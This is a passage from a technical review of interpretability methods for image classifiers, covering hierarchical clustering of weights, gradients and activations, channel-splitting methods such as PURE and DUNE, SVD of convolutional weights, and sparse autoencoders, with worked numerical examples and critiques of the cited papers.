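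$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{(\tilde z\, C_v^\top)\,W_v}{T_v}\right)$$

where $T_v$ controls how sharp the decision is. The product $\tilde z\, C_v^\top$ measures how well the image matches each concept, so every weight belongs to a phrase and not to an anonymous filter.

This is close to the induced hierarchy, as multiplying the matrices in the other order shows. Each child then has a single vector, $C_v^\top$ times its column of $W_v$, and branching compares the dot products of the children's vectors with the image's vector. The only new restriction is that each child's vector must be a linear combination of the node's concept vectors. If a node had as many independent concepts as $\tilde z$ has entries, their combinations could produce any vector, and the phrases would impose no restriction. This is why even random concepts can give high accuracy when there are enough of them, as Wang and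 Paschke report from earlier work, and a classifier might then use an unrelated concept such as "body paint" to recognise a cat.

Their tree reduces the problem by giving each node only a few concepts, and they report the same accuracy as models that use all the concepts at once. But a phrase still gets its meaning from CLIP's text encoder, and a high match with "whiskers" doesn't prove that the model detected whiskers in the image.

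*HCL-FF* uses its induced hierarchy to guide training rather than to explain the network. *Free-Grained Hierarchical Visual Recognition* (2025) trains a vision transformer to recognise a bird's order, family and species at successive layers. Layers 8, 10 and 12 worked best of the combinations tested. This hierarchy comes from biology, but the network makes the coarse decisions at intermediate layers, whereas Wan and colleagues make all of theirs from the final features. ProtoTree, which *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) lists among tree-based explanations, combines a decision tree with learned prototypes, so a branch can refer to an example of what it tests for.

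The most readable trees consist of questions in plain English. *Decomposing Visual Classification* (2025) uses such trees, which language models drafted and a person corrected. The first question in the tree for traffic signs is about the sign's main shape, and the tree has a maximum depth of 16. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, answers the questions until it reaches a class.

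Mesabah, Elmansoury and colleagues (2026), in *MYOPIA*, tested this with three models on four datasets. In all twelve combinations, the models were less accurate with the tree than when asked for the class directly. Long paths may be part of the reason. A model that answered each question correctly 97% of the time, with independent errors, would answer all sixteen questions on a path correctly only 61% of the time. Mesabah and colleagues also found that the models were 9.5 to 13.8 points more accurate about the attributes of a class when given its name than when given the image.

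GPT-4o and the other two models are no longer recent, so the gap may be smaller now.

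## What changes when weights, gradients or activations are clustered

The class tree of Wan and colleagues groups the weight vectors of a network's final layer, and the decision modes of Zhang and colleagues group the gradients that act as weights for single photographs. *What do CNN neurons learn* (Dai, 2020) clusters the activations themselves.

A tree of activations describes what the lower part of the network detects, and a tree of gradients describes how the upper part would use it.

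| | Class weights | Per-image gradients | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leaf is | one class's weight vector | one photograph's rationale | one class's average feature maps, or one photograph's feature maps |
| A merge means | the final layer weights the same features for both groups of classes | the class score depends on the same filters in both groups of photographs | the same filters respond to both groups |
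| Question answered | Which classes does the final layer treat as similar? | Which filters could change the score, and for which photographs? | Which classes or photographs look similar to the filters? |
| Needs images? | no | yes | yes |

In all three cases, a merge shows only that two groups are similar. In an activation tree, for example, a node that joins cats and dogs needn't correspond to anything the network computes. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026), which studies a different kind of hierarchy, describes the inner nodes of trees built by clustering as purely structural connection points. Wan and colleagues' tree is a partial exception, because it uses the averaged vectors of its inner nodes to make predictions.

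### Clustering classes by their average activations

Dai's first algorithm builds a tree of classes. For a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, it averages the output of the top convolutional layer over all the images of each class. The distance between two classes with average outputs $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$ is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1-\cos(\mu_a,\mu_b)\big)$$

The algorithm then clusters the classes agglomeratively. When it merges two nodes, it averages their distances to every remaining node, so a single class counts as much as a whole group. If a group of five classes is 0.1 from "ship" and a single class is 0.3 from it, their merged node is 0.2 from "ship".

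Cat and dog merge at the lowest level of the tree, and the ten classes eventually form two large groups. Bird and plane are also close, although a taxonomy would put them far apart. When Dai added random noise as an eleventh class, its nearest neighbour was bird. The network classifies nearly all random noise as birds, and Dai found the same after retraining from different random weights and with VGG-16. The tree therefore agrees with the network's behaviour in this case, although Dai couldn't explain why the network does this.

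Dai also observes that cat lies at the centre of the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the classes with the smallest total distance. Dai suggests this partly explains why the network mistakes unfamiliar objects for cats. This evidence is weaker because the figures for those mistakes come from a separate network that could only answer "cat" or "dog". That network classified 93.1% of ships as cats, while another, which could only answer "plane" or "dog", classified 95.1% of them as planes.

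Average activations can also make classes look similar because of filters that don't help to tell them apart. Suppose three filters have average activations of 10, 1 and 0 on cats and 10, 0 and 1 on cars. The cosine similarity is 0.99 because of the first filter, which responds equally to both classes. A weight tree can avoid this if the final layer gives that filter little weight.

Class trees built from weights and from features should still often agree. *HCL-FF* justifies clustering class weights by treating each weight vector as a prototype of its class, because features of a given length score highest when they point in the same direction as the weights. If training moves each class's features towards its weight vector, clustering the features should give similar groups to clustering the weights.

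Wan and colleagues also built an alternative hierarchy from activations, using information gain to choose splits on the network's features. With ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, this tree reached 64.45% accuracy, against 77.09% for the weight tree. However, they chose splits that separated the labelled training images instead of clustering class averages, so the result doesn't show that weights are better than activations for clustering.

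*An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) builds activation trees whose leaves are density peaks, places where many images have similar activations, rather than classes chosen in advance. Near the network's output, there is about one peak per class. Among the peaks large enough to include in the tree for animals, the most common class made up 89.9% of a peak's images on average. The first split in that tree separated mammals from other animals. This is better evidence that the network groups images by class than a tree of class averages would be, because averaging by label builds the classes into the tree.

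### Removing one filter at each merge

Dai's second algorithm works within one class and is meant to find the order in which the network uses its filters. Each photograph starts as a leaf with all $d$ filters available. The algorithm merges the two nodes with the most similar activations and averages their vectors. It then picks a "critical filter" for the new node and removes that filter from the ones available there.

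Let $U$ and $V$ be the filters still available at two nodes $u$ and $v$, and let $u_U$ be the activations of $u$ with all other filters set to zero. The critical filter is

$$F = \arg\min_{f\in U\cap V}\; \frac{\cos\big(u_{U\setminus\{f\}},\,v_{V\setminus\{f\}}\big)}{\cos(u_U,\,v_V)}$$

This is the filter whose removal lowers the similarity most, so it usually responds strongly in both nodes. The new node keeps $U\cap V$ without $F$.

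Here are invented activations for three photographs of horses, with each feature map reduced to one number:

| Photograph | Head | Mane | Legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 12 | 0 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 12 | 0 |

A and B merge first, with a similarity of 0.85. Removing the head filter would reduce their similarity to 0, so the head filter is critical and the new node keeps only the mane and leg filters. Its average vector is (12, 2.5, 2.5). When C joins, removing the mane filter reduces the similarity to 0, so the mane filter is critical and only the leg filter remains.

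Dai's example is a tree for the CIFAR-10 horse class. From the root down, Dai describes filters that detect the horse's head or torso, then its mane and neck, and finally the direction in which it stands. The features are meant to go from common to specific.

The printed rule seems to favour the opposite order. In the small example, all three photographs activate the head filter, but the algorithm removes it at the lowest merge, so it can't be critical any higher up. Filters that respond strongly to the whole class tend to disappear near the leaves. Dai's code may differ from the pseudocode, or the example may show only selected filters. Dai acknowledges that the algorithm gives only an approximate order.

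The number of photographs also limits how many filters the algorithm can remove. Let $R_s$ be the set of filters removed at node $s$ or anywhere below it. A single photograph has lost no filters. When nodes covering $m_u$ and $m_v$ photographs merge, the new node has lost every filter that either child had lost, plus one more. If each child has lost at most one filter fewer than its number of photographs, then

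$$|R_s| \le |R_u| + |R_v| + 1 \le (m_u-1)+(m_v-1)+1 = m-1$$

where $m=m_u+m_v$. So a node covering $m$ photographs has lost at most $m-1$ filters. The algorithm is supposed to stop when every node directly below the root has one filter left. Each of those nodes must therefore have lost $d-1$ filters and cover at least $d$ photographs. With the 512 filters of a standard ResNet18's top layer, and CIFAR-10's 5,000 training photographs per class, there can be at most nine such nodes.

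A node that joins $m$ photographs one at a time loses exactly $m-1$ filters. If two branches have already lost the same filters, merging them removes only one more. In a balanced tree where this always happens, the node containing all 4,096 photographs has lost only 12 filters. Branches are likely to lose some of the same filters, because the strongest horse filters will probably be critical in many of them. The algorithm could then merge every photograph into one node with hundreds of filters left, and the pseudocode has no instruction for that case.

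It is also unclear how much the tree describes the network's decisions. The algorithm never uses the weights above the top convolutional layer, so it can count a filter as critical even if the filter has no effect on the horse score. As written, the algorithm also compares feature maps cell by cell, so if the head is on the left in one photograph and on the right in another, the same head filter may contribute nothing to their similarity. This could be why the direction of the horse appears in the tree. But a standard ResNet18 averages each feature map before the final layer, so moving the peak within the map doesn't change the score.

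Dai doesn't test the filter tree quantitatively. One useful test would be to switch off the critical filters along a photograph's path and compare the drop in the horse score with the drop from switching off other filters that respond as strongly.

### When every photograph has the same rationale

The gradient tree has a different limit, which Zhang and colleagues don't discuss but which follows from their definition of a rationale. In a standard ResNet, global average pooling turns each of the final feature maps into its average, and a single linear layer computes the class score. If the maps have $L$ by $L$ cells and the class weight for filter $d$ is $w_d$, the score is

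$$y = \sum_d w_d\,\frac{1}{L^2}\sum_{i,j}x_{ij}^{(d)} + b$$

so the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_{ij}^{(d)}} = \frac{w_d}{L^2}$$

The gradient no longer depends on the activations, so every photograph has the same rationale, and every pair of rationales has a cosine similarity of 1. Merging two nodes simplifies the tree and leaves the predicted scores essentially unchanged, so the algorithm keeps merging until one mode remains. Apart from the scaling for each filter's average activation, that mode is the class's weight vector, which is already a leaf in Wan and colleagues' tree.

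Suppose the class weights for a bird's head, wings and feet are 2, 3 and 3. A photograph of a perched bird has activations of 3, 0 and 2, and one of a flying bird has 3, 4 and 0. Their rationales are identical, so a gradient tree can't separate them. Their activations have a similarity of only 0.50, so an activation tree could. Their filter contributions (6, 0 and 6 for the perched bird, and 6, 12 and 0 for the flying one) differ only because their activations do.

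This argument applies to the feature maps after the last ReLU, which are the ones Zhang and colleagues use. Before that ReLU, the gradient is zero wherever the ReLU is off, so the rationales can vary with the activations. The rationales can also vary at earlier layers, where more ReLUs lie between the filters and the score.

A gradient tree would have nothing to group at the top convolutional layer of a standard ResNet, although skip connections don't rule out such a tree. The VGG networks and AlexNet that Zhang and colleagues used avoid this problem because they have ReLUs between their fully connected layers.

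The single mode would at least be accurate. Because the gradient is the same in every cell, averaging it over the map loses no information, and a mode that keeps all the filters gives the exact contributions for every photograph. In the VGG trees the gradient varies, which makes the approximations lossy but also makes the trees informative.

Class trees, by contrast, suit a ResNet better than VGG-16. In VGG-16, the final layer receives its input from hidden units in the previous fully connected layer, so a tree of the final layer's weights doesn't directly show which filters distinguish the classes.

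### Following clusters from layer to layer

In *PathFinder*, İrsoy and Alpaydın (2022) also cluster activations, but they run k-means separately at each layer to divide the images into a chosen number of groups, instead of building a tree. An image's "decision path" is the sequence of groups it passes through. Unlike branches of a class tree, these paths can separate at one layer and rejoin at the next.

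For a small network that classifies handwritten digits, İrsoy and Alpaydın used 30 groups at the second convolutional layer and 15 at the fully connected layer. Four paths covered 97.3% of the zeros. They began in four groups, which correspond to four ways of writing a zero, and met in a single group at the next layer. The network apparently treats the writing styles differently at first and similarly later, a change that a tree built at only one of these layers couldn't show.

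The 97.3% measures how many zeros the four paths cover, not how well a path predicts the network's output. To measure prediction, Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Cluster Paths*, trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to predict a network's answer from an image's path alone. For a network that classifies hair colour, the forest agreed with the network 81% of the time when the final layer had five groups and about 90% when it had fifteen. This agreement doesn't prove that the groups caused the network's answers.

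Paths also become hard to read in larger networks. Kroeger and Bindschaedler clustered four layers of an ImageNet vision transformer and found 28,712 different paths. The thousand most common ones covered only 47% of the images.

Shifting an image slightly can change its path. Shifts of up to 5% of a photograph's width and height left an average of 80.6% of the group assignments unchanged and changed the predicted class for only about 9% of the images. So two versions of a photograph can have different explanations even when the network predicts the same class. The difference could reflect a real change inside the network, or just activations near the boundary between two groups. The tests kept the network and the groups fixed, so they don't show whether a newly trained network would produce similar paths.

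### Would retraining produce the same tree?

Wan and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Dai don't report how much their trees change when they retrain the same network from different random weights. The difference between Wan and colleagues' ResNet10 and WideResNet trees could therefore be partly due to chance.

The cophenetic correlation is a standard way to compare two such trees. It compares their cophenetic distances, where the distance between two classes is the height at which they first join. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) uses it to check whether methods for tracing language models' outputs to their training data form the same groups across models and tasks. It would also work for class trees from repeated training runs.

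Suppose one run joins cat and dog at a height of 0.04, car and bicycle at 0.20, and the two pairs at 0.79. Another run joins cat and dog at 0.10, then adds car at 0.40 and bicycle at 0.80. Over the six pairs of classes, the cophenetic correlation between the two trees is only 0.37, though both join cat and dog first. A correlation near 1 across many runs would be good evidence that the tree is a stable result of the architecture and training data.

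The length of training matters too. In *Hypernym Bias*, Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025) compared distances between ImageNet classes in a network's activations with distances in WordNet. The correlation rose quickly in the first five epochs, peaked at about 0.6 in the middle of training, and then declined. It was highest in the top layers. They didn't build trees from the activations, but a tree built in the middle of training would probably match WordNet better than one built at the end.

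They relate the decline to neural collapse, a state that classifiers can approach when training continues after they fit the training set perfectly. Images of each class end up with nearly the same features, and the class averages become equally far apart. Measured from their overall average and scaled to length 1, $K$ class averages sum to zero. If every pair has the same cosine similarity $c$, the squared length of that sum is

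$$K + K(K-1)c = 0, \qquad c = -\frac{1}{K-1}$$

With ten classes, every pair has a similarity of −0.11, so cats are no closer to dogs than to lorries, and the clustering depends on whatever small differences remain. Clustering the class weights doesn't help, because in this state they line up with the class averages. A network can therefore have almost perfect training accuracy and still produce an arbitrary class tree.

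Building hierarchies from partly trained ResNet18 weights didn't clearly improve accuracy for Wan and colleagues, though stopping earlier might produce a more meaningful tree. With the best of these trees, accuracy was 94.88% on CIFAR-10 and 76.04% on CIFAR-100, compared with 94.82% and 77.09% with the tree from fully trained weights. The networks were also trained to follow their trees, so similar accuracies don't mean that the trees were similar.

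## Separating mixed filters after training

Training with a filter loss or class gates produces a new network, so it doesn't help someone who needs to understand an existing classifier. Other methods start with a trained network and try to separate the patterns that share a filter.

In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) separate a mixed filter by rearranging its weights. They assume that when two unrelated patterns activate one filter, the signals reach it through different channels of the layer below. They tested the idea on the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

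### Splitting a channel for clocks and cauliflowers

Hesse and colleagues' main example is channel 1660, which responds to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. To find such channels, they measure how much each channel contributes to a class score by multiplying its activation by its gradient. They count a channel as relevant to a class if it supplies more than 3% of the layer's total contribution in at least 75% of the class's training images.

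A channel relevant to two classes, such as two breeds of dog, might still detect a single pattern that both share. To check, the method averages, for each class, how much every channel in the previous layer contributes to this one, then compares the two lists of averages by cosine similarity. It treats the channel as mixed if the similarity is below 0.5, as it was for clocks and cauliflowers (0.47).

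Suppose the channel has just three inputs, with these invented values:

| Input from the previous layer | Weight | Contribution on a clock | Contribution on a cauliflower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight bars | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Bumpy texture | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Bright patch | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The channel's activation is 11 on both images, and the two lists have a similarity of 25/61, or 0.41. The method inserts a new layer in which three channels replace this one. The clock channel keeps the weights for bars and bright patches, the cauliflower channel keeps those for texture and bright patches, and a residual channel keeps only the weight for bright patches. On the clock image, they output 11, 5 and 5. The network then adds the outputs of the clock and cauliflower channels and subtracts the residual channel's output, which gives the original activation, 11 + 5 − 5 = 11.

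This works for any input. If $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the weights that matter mainly to one pattern and $w_S$ are the rest, then

$$(w_A + w_S) + (w_B + w_S) - w_S = w_A + w_B + w_S = w$$

The network has to add the three channels before applying the ReLU, since a ReLU on each channel could change the sum.

The method assigns an input to cauliflowers if its average contribution on cauliflowers, multiplied by a factor $\rho$ between 0 and 1, exceeds its contribution on clocks. It picks the $\rho$ that best separates the new channels' activations on training images of the two classes.

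Hesse and colleagues then used validation images to measure all the channels that met their definition of mixed. On images of the first class, the matching new channel had 114% of the original channel's activation and the other had −9%. On images of the second class, the figures were 125% and −21%. The residual was close to 0% in both cases, so the inputs that both patterns share mostly cancel out. In the invented example, the shared inputs don't cancel out, so the clock channel still outputs 5 on a cauliflower.

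The published percentages should add up to 100% for each class, but they add up to 105% and 104%, which is more than rounding can explain. The paper doesn't report the network's accuracy before and after the split, though the algebra guarantees that it stays the same. That guarantee holds for any division of the weights, even a random one, so unchanged predictions are no evidence that the new channels are meaningful. The activations are better evidence, as are the images that Hesse and colleagues synthesised to excite each channel. The original channel's image mixed clock parts with cauliflower patterns, while the new channels' images mostly showed one or the other, with faint traces of cauliflower in the clock channel.

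### The classes still share a weight

Splitting a channel doesn't change how the network uses it. Both new channels feed into the original one and therefore affect the class scores through the same weights, so a clock still raises the cauliflower score.

Splitting a mixed filter can make classes look more similar in a tree built from class weights. In the earlier invented example, cat had the weights (4, 3, 0) and car had (0, 3, 4), and the shared filter detected legs and car fronts. If we split that filter exactly and leave out the residual, both halves keep the weight 3, which gives (4, 3, 3, 0) and (0, 3, 3, 4). The similarity between cat and car rises from 0.36 to 0.53. Lossless splitting can't give each class a weight only for its own pattern, though retraining could. After a split, it makes more sense to cluster contributions (weights times activations), because a cat photograph activates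 only the leg half and a car photograph only the car-front half.

### Which mixed channels the method covers

The method covers channels that combine two patterns from different classes. It would miss the filter for a cat's head and legs, since both patterns belong to one class. The 3% threshold is also strict. In a layer of 2,048 channels, the average share is about 0.05%, so a channel must contribute about sixty times the average to qualify.

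A filter could also fail the similarity test without being mixed. The torsos of a woolly sheep and a smooth-haired cow, for example, might activate a "grazing animal" filter through different textures. According to the supplement to *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, almost all the class pairs below the 0.5 threshold are far apart in WordNet, which makes such errors less likely. But WordNet distance reflects differences in meaning, and unrelated objects can have the same shape, so a filter that detects that shape could still fail the test.

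Hesse and colleagues set the thresholds by hand and call the work a proof of concept. They suggest applying the split repeatedly to channels with more than two patterns. They chose the last layer partly because they expected its concepts to be easier to separate. In a standard ResNet-50, though, a skip connection adds a signal to that layer's output, and splitting the layer's weights doesn't separate patterns mixed in that signal.

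### Clustering instead of class labels

A year earlier, *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) separated the patterns mixed in a filter without using class labels. For each of the 100 images that activate a filter most, PURE lists how much every channel in the layer below contributed to the activation. It then groups these lists with k-means, usually into two groups per filter. The centre of each group represents a "virtual" neuron. To find out which pattern activated the filter in a new image, PURE computes the image's list and chooses the nearest centre. One filter separated into lipsticks and boars, another into printed letters and orcas.

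*Disentangling Neuron Representations With Concept Vectors* (O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues, 2023) had earlier grouped images by the activations in the filter's own layer, which depend on everything in the picture. Two images that activate a filter for vegetation on the horizon can therefore have very different activations in that layer if one also contains an aeroplane and the other a boat. The lists in PURE include only what contributed to the filter's activation. Dreyer and colleagues cropped each image to the region that activated the filter and compared the crops using CLIP. In ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, PURE separated the crops better than clustering by activations did. For ResNet-101, it did almost as well as grouping the crops directly with DINOv2, a large vision model trained without labels.

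CLIP does not always separate images by what the filter detects. One filter seems to detect triangles in both toy windmills and dogs' ears, but CLIP separates the windmills from the dogs even though the filter responds to the same shape in both. The number of groups is also a problem, because k-means splits clean filters as well as mixed ones, and two groups are too few for a filter with three patterns. Splitting clearly helped only a few hundred of the 2,048 filters in ResNet-50's last layer, so most of them may be fairly clean, at least in their strongest responses.

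PURE doesn't alter the network, so it can't affect accuracy. But a virtual neuron has no weights of its own, so researchers can't switch it off or synthesise an image that activates it. Hesse and colleagues wanted real channels for this reason.

*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026), which Hesse co-wrote, combines the two approaches. It clusters the contributions without labels, then turns each cluster into a channel with its own weights. If an input matters clearly more to some clusters than to the rest, those clusters share its weight equally. Otherwise, all the clusters share it equally. The new weights add up to the old ones without a residual. In the clock example, each new channel would get half the weight for bright patches, so the two channels would output 8.5 and 2.5 on a clock.

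The clustering algorithm used by Bağcı and colleagues determines the number of clusters and can leave a unit whole. In one run on DINOv2, it split 673 of 768 units. When they divided the weights at random instead, they got much worse results on all three of their interpretability measures, so the improvement doesn't come just from having more units. The method handles only fully connected layers and one-by-one convolutions, so it can't yet split the three-by-three filters of VGG-16.

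### Directions instead of filters

The strongest pattern that a layer responds to may not belong to any single filter. Praggastis, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *The SVD of Convolutional Weights*, look for such patterns in the weights. They flatten each filter into one row of a matrix $W$. For VGG-16's top convolutional layer, this gives 512 rows and 3 × 3 × 512 = 4,608 columns. The singular value decomposition then factors the matrix as

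$$W = U S V^\top$$

The columns of $V$ are orthogonal input patterns, and each column of $U$ is the combination of output channels that the matching pattern activates. The singular values on the diagonal of $S$ measure how strongly the layer amplifies each pattern.

For example, suppose a layer has two filters with weights (3, 1) and (1, 3) on two inputs. The layer amplifies an input with equal entries, such as (1, 1), by a factor of 4 and spreads the result evenly over both channels. It amplifies an input with opposite entries, such as (1, −1), by only 2. The pattern it amplifies most is therefore shared equally by both filters, and examining them one at a time would obscure it.

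Praggastis and colleagues then link these directions to classes. A direction is significant for a class if the average signal along it exceeds a threshold in a set share of the class's images, typically 75%. Directions that are significant for the same classes form a group, and groups with more classes rank higher in a hierarchy. In a small network for handwritten digits, the second convolutional layer had ten significant directions in four groups, one of which was significant for all ten digits. In a middle layer of a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, the synthesised images for directions linked to living things had softer edges than those for directions linked to vehicles.

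These are illustrations, and the paper doesn't test whether people understand singular vectors better than filters. Praggastis and colleagues acknowledge that averaging the signal over the whole image also loses information about where it was concentrated. More basically, singular vectors have to be at right angles to each other, but useful visual patterns can overlap, as those for a cat's face and a dog's face probably do.

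### More features than channels

A layer with $n$ channels has at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but it can store more than $n$ features if their directions overlap somewhat. Olah and colleagues proposed this idea, called superposition.

Two channels can carry three features without error as long as only one feature is present at a time. Suppose the features have directions 120 degrees apart: $(1, 0)$, $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. A later layer reads each feature by taking the dot product of the activations with its direction and applying a ReLU. If only the first feature is present, the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU sets the two negative ones to zero. If the first two features are present together, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so both features are read at half their correct values. The scheme therefore suits features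 that rarely occur together, such as clocks and cauliflowers.

In this example, all three features affect the first channel, and two of them also affect the second. Splitting the channels one at a time would break each feature into several fragments. Bağcı and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with DUNE. It splits each unit independently, so it can produce new units for the same concept in several places. Fong and Vedaldi found that combinations of filters usually outline concepts at least as well as the best single filter, which also suggests that the single filter is often the wrong unit of analysis.

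### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to copy a layer's activations by way of a much longer list of features, only a few of which may be active at once. In a common version, it turns the activations $a$ into features $z$ and back into a copy $\hat a$:

$$z = \text{TopK}(W_e a + b_e), \qquad \hat a = W_d z + b_d$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the others to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between $a$ and $\hat a$. Each column of $W_d$ is the direction that represents one feature, so a feature can involve every channel in the layer. The directions don't have to be at right angles to each other.

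The autoencoder usually copies the activations imperfectly. In the example with two channels, suppose it has learned the three directions and computes each feature's strength as a dot product with that feature's direction. When the first two features are present, it computes 0.5 for each, so the copied activations are half as large as the originals. A better encoder would reduce the error, but limiting the number of active features makes some error hard to avoid.

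Bağcı and colleagues compared several designs on DINOv2, which is a vision transformer, not a convolutional network. The autoencoders had 6,144 features for a layer of 768 numbers. Coherence measures how similar a feature's 100 strongest images are. Predictability is the correlation between a feature's actual activations and those predicted from a one-concept description. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the activations that the copy reproduces, and stability measures how closely the features match between repeated runs. All values are percentages:

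| Method | Coherence | Predictability | ImageNet accuracy | $R^2$ | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original layer | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3 | 100 | – |
| Basic autoencoder | 19.3 | 10.8 | 77.6 | 47.8 | 13.3 |
| JumpReLU | 22.6 | 8.1 | 84.3 | 99.97 | 13.4 |
| TopK | 47.6 | 26.7 | 82.2 | 88.6 | 81.2 |
| Matryoshka | 52.1 | 30.2 | 82.1 | 88.7 | 50.8 |
| Archetypal | 51.6 | 33.0 | 81.3 | 84.8 | 86.9 |
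| Matching pursuit | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9 | 90.3 | 78.1 |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3 | 100 | 91.7 |

The last three autoencoders in the table are designs from 2025, and their features are much more coherent than the original units. Replacing the layer with their copies lowers accuracy by 1.4 to 3 points. The drop in accuracy understates the copying error. The basic autoencoder loses more than half of the variation but only 6.7 points of accuracy, because much of what it loses doesn't affect the class. A good copy also doesn't guarantee interpretable features. JumpReLU, which zeroes features below a learned threshold, copies the layer almost perfectly, but its features are less coherent than the original units.

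Matryoshka features are known to be unstable. About half the similarity between them disappears when training starts from different random weights, so some of them may reflect the particular run more than the network. The archetypal design, which addresses this problem, is more stable.

DUNE has the best scores here, but its developers ran the comparison, and the ranking depends on the measure used. When three vision-language models judged which of two sets of images was more coherent, DUNE won 67% of its comparisons, while semi-NMF, an older matrix factorisation method, won 78%, even though its reconstruction has an $R^2$ of only 57%.

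Many coherence scores also depend on the model that compares the images. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026), whose experiments include ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, finds that such models differ in how closely their image vectors cluster around a common direction. If unrelated photographs have a similarity of 0.6 in one model and 0.1 in another, a coherence score of 0.65 is only slightly above that baseline in the first model but far above it in the second.

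Switching features off is a more demanding test. Bağcı and colleagues used LLaVA-OneVision, a model that describes images in words. For an object such as a cake, they found the features that supported its presence and set them to zero. With DUNE, the object disappeared from 69% of the descriptions, and 56% of the other objects remained. With four of the best autoencoders, it disappeared from only 10% to 12%. Pushing the features below zero worked better. At its best setting, the matching pursuit autoencoder removed 53% of the target objects and kept 60% of the others. Some of the damage came from the copying itself, since inserting the archetypal autoencoder without changing any features removed 9% of the target objects and a fifth of the others.

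Results on convolutional classifiers are scarcer. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes an autoencoder with 16,384 features, 16 of them active at a time, for a ResNet-18 trained on a hundred ImageNet classes. Giving more weight to the dimensions that were already clean made the features more consistent. Consistency was measured by how many of a feature's strongest images came from one class, so a good detector for heads of all species would have scored badly. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that features from DINOv2 performed competitively on images unlike the training data, which suggests that they capture more than quirks of one dataset.

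### What each approach costs

The figures below come from different networks and tasks, so they show what kind of overhead each method adds, but not which method adds the least. The weight counts are calculated from the layer sizes and assume three-by-three filters in the layer that comes with the filter loss. Matching pursuit uses the same matrix to find features and to reconstruct the activations, so it needs about half as many weights as an autoencoder with two matrices.

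| Method | Accuracy | Added weights | Match with the original network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter loss, VGG-16, one class | 98.7% to 95.4% | 2.4 million | none guaranteed: training changes the network |
| Channel split, ResNet-50 | unchanged by construction | 1,024 per channel | exact |
| PURE, ResNets | unchanged | none | exact, but without separate channels |
| DUNE, DINOv2 | unchanged at 84.3% | 16.5 million | exact |
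| Matching pursuit autoencoder, DINOv2 | 84.3% to 82.9% | 4.7 million | $R^2$ of 90.3% |

The filter loss requires a full training run, but the finished network runs with only one extra layer and the masks. DUNE took 26 to 30 hours on one graphics processor to split a single layer, though Bağcı and colleagues call the implementation unoptimised. Afterwards, the model took 17% more time per batch of images. Most of the autoencoders added about 10%, while matching pursuit nearly tripled the time.

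Researchers can read an autoencoder's features without replacing the layer with it. The network then keeps its accuracy, but the explanation leaves out the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to copy. The autoencoder's size can still be a problem for small networks. With a separate encoder and decoder, the autoencoder for ResNet-18 has about 17 million weights, while ResNet-18 itself has roughly 11 million.
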